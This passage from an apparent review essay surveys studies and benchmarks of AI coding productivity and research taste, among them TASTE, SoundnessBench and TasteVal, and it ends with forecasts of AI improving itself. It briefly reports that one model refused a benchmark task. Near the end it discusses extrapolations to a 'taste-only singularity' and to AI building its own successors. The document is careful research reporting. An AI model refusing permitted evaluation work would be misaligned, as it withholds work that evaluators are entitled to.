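Other studies show signs of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very productive contributors probably account for it. AI code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, although He and colleagues found no such difference.

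Acceptance by a maintainer is a sound criterion only if the maintainer's standards and attention stay the same. METR could assume this in its merge study because it paid the reviewers to judge each change, but a company that counts merges cannot, particularly if it rewards them. Counts of merged code can also overstate the gain in useful work. For this reason, when Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per contributor, Kwa took it as evidence of more than a twofold uplift, not an eightfold one.

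### From written code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain remains at later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They separated autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of edits that a developer saves together, and a release is a version of the program that a project publishes for its users. The last column adds up the effects of the three kinds of tool.

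| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

People may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits rose by a lasting 23%, some of which may be a real benefit. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain the 109% rise in commits with AI tools. They might explain the smaller 20% rise in releases, although the products without AI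 had smaller effects at every stage.

They explain the shrinking effects by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide which edits belong together, review them, and judge when a program is ready to publish. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and with everything set to 1 before adoption, each stage works like this:

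output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised the lines of code to 3.28 times the earlier level. If human effort stays the same, the formula predicts that the number of files changed will rise to 1.55 times, close to the observed 1.51. Under the formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that number to only 1.59 times. Agents exceeded that limit, with 2.87 times as many files changed, which suggests that they also do some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It fits five numbers with two adjustable values, so the good fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

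Some of the shrinkage may come from the measures. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the count of lines. The count of releases can understate gains, because a project that publishes once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release without changing the count. The effect on releases also built up slowly, so it might be larger after a year than after 30 weeks.

Demirer and colleagues used app store data to check whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer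 than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer than three months to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Use is also a flawed criterion because an app's popularity depends on advertising and on how much free time people have, just as a paper's citations depend on fashion and its author's fame. The researchers could not see downloads from Apple's store, so they counted ratings instead. They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use, which may save a lot of work even if it has only a dozen users.

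The size of the gain also depends on the people and projects studied. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, involved experienced developers working on established projects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers programmers in general, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%.

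Criterion validity requires that models with higher benchmark scores produce larger gains, and none of this evidence establishes whether they do. The closest evidence is how developers' output changed after new models were released, and the two large studies reached different conclusions about it. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The gain in commits was stable while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 replaced them. They concluded that better models, rather than practice, caused the rise. A study by He and colleagues found that output grew with each developer's accumulated use, but it could not isolate the effect of new models. In their analysis, a fictitious model release, placed in a month without a real one, appeared to raise output as much as the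 real releases did.

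## AI research ideas before and after the experiments are run

Unlike a maintainer reading finished code, a researcher has to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. This judgment is called research taste. AI developers do not seem to have handed it to their models. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) notes that METR looked at how four leading companies used agents in early 2026 and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

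To test an AI system's taste in research ideas, an evaluator needs a criterion for a good idea. Experts can rate a written proposal in minutes. Researchers can carry it out, which may take months. Or the evaluator can wait to see which ideas later researchers take up. If experts' ratings predicted the other two outcomes well, evaluators could rely on the ratings alone.

### Carrying out the ideas

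In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues collected ideas for natural-language processing (NLP) projects from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts who did not know where each idea came from rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the idea. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

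| Measure | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

After the experiments were run, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas also ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The lead becomes significant on three of the four measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but the reviews are not independent because each project received four or five of them. Si and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the human ideas were better.

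Ratings depend partly on luck, so if the team had carried out only the highest-rated ideas, those ideas' scores would have tended to fall even if the experts were unbiased. The team assigned ideas at random rather than by rating, so this kind of selection should not explain the drop.

The people who ran the experiments could also have improved or weakened the ideas. Si and colleagues let these participants change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and checked every change. The participants made an average of 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas, most often to the datasets, the models tested or prompt details. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 and 6.42) and for code quality.

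One kind of change affected only AI ideas. Six of them originally included having people, such as native speakers of several languages, judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In at least one case, the planned human study had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement score. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions. The researchers who carried out human ideas also worked longer, 113 hours compared with 94, though those who carried out AI ideas knew their topics slightly better.

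The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation, which is that they often rated proposals on the assumption that the method would succeed. One wrote that a good paper was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. An evaluator who has only the proposal might do better to ask separately how likely the idea is to work and how much it would matter if it did.

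The most direct measure of criterion validity is the correlation between ideas' scores before and after the experiments are run. Si and colleagues found it weak in most cases, and moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. With 24 ideas, the observed correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 even if the true correlation were zero. The evidence that experts overrated this group of AI ideas is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could not tell good ideas from bad ones within a group.

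The ideas all concerned prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives, because such projects can be finished in three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas current models would produce. The criterion was still expert opinion, though the experts were judging finished projects. Their ratings depended on the skill of whoever did the work and could not measure whether anyone would build on the result.

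### Agreement between experts as the answer key

Carrying out ideas takes so much labour that many tests of research taste use experts' opinions of proposals as the criterion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, who had six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

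Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as researchers outside the pair. The researchers agreed 53% of the time overall before the discussions, which is close to chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only where researchers said they had strong confidence in their judgment, from 59% to 68%.

The discussions may have helped in these cases, but the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons and has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so the rise could be chance. Averaging the two partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57% agreement, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that talking added information. In a model's classification of the transcripts, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems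 or techniques would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

Baig and colleagues then restricted the benchmark to pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. When the team dropped surplus pairs at random instead of by its fixed rule, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

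Filtering out the close calls made the criterion more reliable. But someone choosing between proposals that have already passed a first screening would face mostly close calls, so a high score on TASTE might not predict performance on that decision. The answers also reflect few people's taste, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27 (71% in total), although other people's scores were used to check them.

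The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would also score about 60% on average. The team averaged each model's answers over several versions of the question, which should reduce this noise somewhat. Better evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

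Some of the errors came from the models' tendency to follow instructions. The researchers' guidelines were to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question that prompted it. Models were given the same guidelines but still favoured proposals that fitted the question. On the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, hiding the question from five leading models raised their accuracy by an average of 17 points.

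Critics objected to comparing the models' 60% with the researchers' 77%, because the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. Before discussion, the researchers' own agreement was no better than chance. The team replied that a capable model should benefit more from extra time to reason than from a staged discussion. But it accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their answers. The researchers spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and four discussing it.

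Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE cannot show whether the researchers or the models preferred the better projects. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection meeting for a research fellowship without saying that a model had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that they were AI-written. Like the scores in the earlier study by Si and colleagues, these rankings were opinions about untested ideas.

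Scores from reviewers who have seen the results could be a stronger standard for checking a model's judgments of research ideas. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* by reducing 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to proposals without results. They used the reviewers' scores for the full papers to label 458 proposals unsound and 641 sound. Twelve models then judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

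On average the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. A funder who followed their advice would reduce the share of unsound projects from 42% to only about 37%. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything not clearly strong, the share fell to about 28%, but the models also rejected almost two-thirds of the sound proposals.

These labels may be an unfair test of the models, since a reviewer can find a flaw in the results that nobody could have seen in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound, so hindsight in the labels probably explains only a small part of why the models approve too many proposals.

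### Running the low-ranked experiments too

Agents can now run small experiments for a few dollars, so researchers can test many more ideas than Si and colleagues could. In October 2026, Kanke gave seven NLP papers from roughly the previous two months to six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of several copies.

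Each researcher or team proposed five small experiments inspired by the paper, set a threshold that each result would have to pass, and estimated the probability that it would. They then ranked their five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. One attempt failed because the provider refused the requests, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments. Separate agents ran the experiments, using at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each, and got usable results from 412.

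Running the low-ranked experiments avoids a problem with NIH grants, where nobody learns what the rejected projects would have achieved. If Kanke had run only each agent's first choice, and most had gone well, nobody could have said whether the agent had chosen well or whether all five experiments were good. Running all five shows how a random choice would have done and removes the need to correct for restriction of range.

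Three AI models judged the results and rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound and valuable. A separate search found no close earlier work for these. Kanke later had three models judge how original the experiments were, and they rated only 73 of the 194 as both going beyond the paper and testing something few researchers would have thought of.

The agents' rankings were less impressive than their proposals. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well, trailing the top-ranked one by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the difference, −8 to 15). The study does not show that the rankings have a useful advantage over this method, though seven papers are too few to rule one out. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely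 than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

The order in which agents wrote their experiments did well partly because they wrote the obvious ones first, and the judges tended to prefer those. Kanke had each model list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper. The first experiment an agent wrote appeared on one of these lists in 61% of sets, and the fifth in 35%. The judges also favoured experiments that passed their threshold, mostly because those gave clearer evidence. Agents and judges may therefore agree because they share a preference for safe experiments.

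Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the average success rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the plans did about as well as the agents, so the agents' own reading and search had not measurably improved their forecasts.

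Passing a threshold is also a poor criterion for a good experiment, because the agent sets the threshold. On one paper, four agents tested the same idea and got results that supported it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests and passed 25% of them, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

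The study's main weakness is that no person checked the judgments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each proposed experiments, ran them and served as judges. The judges were blind to which model had proposed each experiment, but they may still favour the kind they would propose themselves. The outcome also depended on which model ran the experiments. The judges found 18% unsound when Claude Opus 5.5 ran them and 3% when GPT-6.1 Sol did.

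A drawback of running every experiment is that the agents knew their ranking would not affect which ones were run. They might rank more carefully if the ranking decided how a limited budget was spent. Kanke proposes giving agents such a budget, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

### Predicting results that already exist

Evaluators can avoid running experiments by asking models to predict results that others have already obtained. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and asked models which method had won on more of them. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

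Wen and colleagues report that untrained models did no better than chance, but the chance score depends on how a model guesses. They showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, while one that arbitrarily picked an idea and chose it in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training, so it may have had some ability to pick the winners, or it may only have been consistent.

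The comparison with human experts used 45 of the pairs. The trained system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five researchers got 22 right. Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, running from about 50% to 77% for the system and from about 35% to 63% for the researchers. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each answer.

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one, so a model could do well on published results by always picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. Their data still leave out most failed ideas that were never written up. The model's accuracy was 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*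 (2026) describes similar training on public leaderboard results, with accuracy equal to or better than that of leading models. It gives no evidence that such predictions help anyone choose ideas.

Agents' own records provide another source of outcomes. For *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for points where two attempts at a task had gone in different directions, or where an agent had abandoned one approach for another. They turned these into 502 questions in which a model must choose the direction that led to success. The model had to choose correctly with the two options shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%. Average accuracy was 62% when the record up to that point already contained the decisive evidence, but 21% when getting that evidence required substantial further work.

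Pan and colleagues also checked whether their test measures anything that a coding benchmark doesn't. Across 11 models, scores correlated 0.63 with SWE-bench Verified, so the test may have incremental validity over that benchmark. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.89. Most of the questions come from software engineering, and most concern how to finish a given task, so they test a narrower kind of taste than choosing what to study. Other researchers measure this narrower kind of taste by how much computing time good choices save.

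### Backdated tests and leaked answers

Backdated tests can check whether a model can predict where a field is heading, using the later literature as the criterion. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 such tasks about AI research, most with cut-off dates of 30 September or 31 December 2025. The models could consult a collection of earlier papers but not the web. Depending on the task, they had to predict which research direction would gain momentum, identify the main obstacle in an area, rank possible projects or choose a suitable place to publish.

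Research agents supported their answers with evidence more clearly than a simpler system that looked up papers and then answered. But their answers matched later developments only slightly better than those of models that answered directly, and only on some kinds of task. Tian and colleagues found that agents often cited relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. An evaluator who checked only the citations would therefore have overestimated how well the agents predicted later developments.

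The later literature is a flawed criterion too, because fashion affects it and three to six months is too short to judge slow-growing ideas. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite as an earlier test of taste, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations over the next 15 months. Models that read short summaries of the ideas predicted the ranking poorly. Such a short citation window may also favour conventional work over novel work.

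Backdated tests can also fail because a model trained on text from after the cut-off may recall which method won instead of predicting it. Even if the training data excludes the original paper, it may include later papers that treat the winning method as standard. Blocking web access does not remove what a model learned in training. Tian and colleagues searched commercial models' answers for explicit mentions of later developments, but a model can use such knowledge without mentioning it.

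The wording of a test question can reveal the answer, because people usually describe an idea after they know the result and may explain the winning method with more care. Wen and colleagues found that papers often describe older methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so they wrote their summaries from each method's original paper. They also made sure that at least one method in each test pair had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and blocked their search tool from finding later papers. In TastyBench, a model did better when it could read the papers' introductions and methods, which often hint at the results.

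The surest way to rule out that a model saw the results in training is to use results that did not exist when it was trained. Kanke came closest to this by choosing papers only weeks old and running new experiments on them. Because the results have to arrive quickly, the test covers experiments that take minutes and not research programmes that take years.

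## Research taste measured as computing time saved

Kanke's agents ranked their experiments before seeing any results, but a researcher usually runs one experiment, learns from it and then chooses the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark for this part of research taste. It gives every participant the same problem and amount of computing time, and measures how quickly each makes progress. By its definition, a model that gets as far as a human expert in half the computing time has twice the expert's "experimental taste". This ratio can be used directly in forecasts of AI progress, which until now have relied on expert guesses about taste.

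### How the test works

The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next, but cannot write or run code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, codes and runs each experiment on one H100 GPU and reports the results without giving advice. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in score should come from the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. A third model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself.

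A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking uses no GPU time, so only the 120-hour limit restricts how long a Researcher can reason.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private so that solutions cannot leak into training data. The tasks include selecting training text, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. They published the instructions for one task they decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages. A Researcher might start with equal shares for each language, then remove menus and spam, then try repeating the scarce Zulu pages. It sees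 a validation score after each attempt, but its final score comes from a separate test set it never sees.

For comparison, 24 experts attempted the tasks with the same Coder and budgets, with at least two experts per task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

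### Turning hours into a ratio

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach that score / GPU hours the model needed

The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget, which is 40 hours in the paper's example. If the model first reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model's final score is one the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

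In the first example, the model could stop improving during its other 20 hours or go on to triple the expert's improvement, and the multiplier would still be 2x. The scale has a similar limit at the bottom, where every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task.

To reduce both problems, Jaffe and Sherburn compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. If Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would get 2.6x. They estimate the conversion rate from models they can compare with both references, and this rate varies up to ninefold between tasks. The figures for the newest models therefore depend on this conversion as well as on direct comparisons of hours with an expert.

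The second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores time and compares only the final results:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. A model that improves on it by 1.5 times as much as the expert does gets 1.5x, so a model can score higher than the expert. But unlike GPU hours, the units of this measure depend on the choice of naive solution. Suppose the score is an error, which the expert reduces to 4.0 and the model to 3.9. The model gets 1.1x if the naive solution has an error of 5.0, but 1.2x if it has an error of 4.5.

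### The results

Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of 20 models six times on each task. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
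| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1, and its figure is based on seven tasks because it refused one. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's result.

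The intervals allow for a different selection of tasks and runs, but not for error in the expert baseline, which comes from about three people per task whose results varied a lot. A fourth expert might have done much better on some tasks. On the other hand, the comparison is between an average over the model's runs and the best of those people's results, so a typical expert would score below 1x.

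A stronger or weaker baseline would mostly shift all the models' scores together. That would affect whether Opus 5.5 "beats the experts" but would have little effect on the measured rate of improvement across models.

### Two trends from the same runs

Among models that were at the frontier when released, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier, which comes from the same runs, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change of pace.

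The most likely reason for the difference is that progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert makes 35% of their total improvement in the first 5 hours, 70% in the first 10, and the rest over the next 30. A model whose performance multiplier rises from 0.35 to 0.70 doubles its compute multiplier, from 5/40 to 10/40. A smaller rise in performance, from 0.70 to 1.00, quadruples the compute multiplier, from 10/40 to 40/40. The effect continues beyond the expert's level, because a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

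The real results follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, each doubling of the performance multiplier came with about two doublings of the compute multiplier. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, it came with more than four. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped earlier, the compute multiplier's recent doubling time lengthened and the performance multiplier's shortened, as expected if the slow final hours explain part of the gap.

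So the acceleration may come less from models learning faster than from their reaching the stage where small gains take experts many hours. The evidence does not settle this. The test for a change of pace in the performance multiplier also peaked in December 2025, but the data were too noisy to distinguish the result from chance (p = 0.12).

Both trends can be useful. A company that is short of GPUs cares about hours saved, even if the final result is only slightly better. The performance multiplier is more useful for judging whether models find much better solutions than experts, and for Opus 5.5 it is only 14% above the baseline.

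Models have also gradually improved at a related skill, predicting experiment results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, because a Researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use GPU time to get it. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

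### What the score captures

Separating the Researcher from the Coder does not seem to distort the results much. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.80x when it did both jobs itself and 0.84x when it worked through the Coder. The interval for the ratio of these multipliers is 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

The clear scoring rule probably matters more. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation set and did not tell the models how their work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.057x, though with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring rule, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who faced the same uncertainty. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both had the rule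 and about 9.5 times as efficient when neither did. This is weak evidence that models improve as quickly on the messier tasks, since it comes from only two models.

High scores did not require new ideas. A model classified 540 final submissions by how much they departed from published methods and identified no invented components in any of them. Most of the efficient runs combined existing techniques. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so 40 GPU hours on tasks like these may leave little room for invention. The benchmark cannot show whether models would do worse than people on problems that require invention.

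The experts were also more careful in a way the score does not directly measure. In the strongest human runs, they first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, although it scored higher overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons why the models' scores may be too low. They made little effort to find the best software and settings for the models. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary, so a model with the same budget might do considerably better. In one test, they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, which raised its efficiency by an estimated 38% for 53% more money, although the interval around that estimate includes no improvement. AI companies may also not yet be training models specifically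 for experimental taste, in which case progress could speed up when they start.

### From the score to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In that model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which researchers can run experiments. Better AI software improves taste, but each further improvement in software is harder to find. If S is the efficiency of AI software, and taste grows in proportion to Sᵐ while the rate of experiments stays the same, then

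growth rate of S ∝ Sᵐ⁻ᵝ

where β is how quickly research gets harder. If m is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. The result depends on how fast taste improves, so the 3-month trend matters much more here than whether Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as an expert.

The AI Futures Model relates taste to general ability instead of to the calendar, so Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted their results against the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index, while by their reckoning Kokotajlo's settings imply a doubling about every 8. Replacing his figure with theirs changes the forecast considerably:

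| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligent AI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligent AI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their 95% interval for the doubling rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure, so the TasteVal data do not rule out the settings they replaced.

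The extrapolation also requires the recent trend to continue, but that trend covers less than a year of models and might slow if further progress depends on new ideas. It also requires taste in real AI research to improve as much per point of general ability as it does on these eight tasks. The tasks have fast, reliable scoring and run on one GPU, while leading companies run many large experiments at once, and an idea that works for a small model may fail for a large one. Saving half the time on one GPU is also different from needing half as many GPUs, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results. Jaffe and Sherburn think efficiency with many GPUs may be growing even faster, but they have not measured it.

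The least supported assumption is that the skills TasteVal leaves out, especially choosing a problem, improve at the same rate as those it covers. Other benchmarks suggest that models are weaker at these skills. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of research but fell far short on concrete approaches, although this comparison penalises good ideas that nobody published. In tests by Baig and colleagues, the best model agreed with researchers' choices between proposals less often than other researchers did.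 But all these results describe models' current ability, and a weak skill can still improve quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated an effect of about 0.09 per index point, below the 0.154 their model requires, but had left out research taste. Adding it makes self-sustaining progress possible for most of the values they consider plausible, provided that AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself for only some of those values, and for none once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

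Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has changed his forecast after discussing the benchmark and recent AI results in mathematics in *Import AI 476* (2026). He now thinks that AI capable of building its own successors is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the models did not have to choose a problem or train a successor, and that final performance had not accelerated. Hall and Myers describe the TasteVal result as a doubling in AI's ability to "self-direct research", a broader claim than a test with assigned problems can support.

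None of this evidence establishes criterion validity, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not compare the scores with any research outcome outside the benchmark. Even a strong correlation with such an outcome could mostly reflect general ability. Among frontier models, position on the Epoch Capabilities Index already explains about 95% of the variation in the compute multiplier, when the fit allows for the change of pace at GPT-5.2. Faster progress inside a company would not be enough evidence either. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* noted that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster. A more direct check would give several models the same computing budget to plan experiments on a company's unfinished projects, and see whether those with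 higher TasteVal scores make more progress.

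## Research papers written by AI agents

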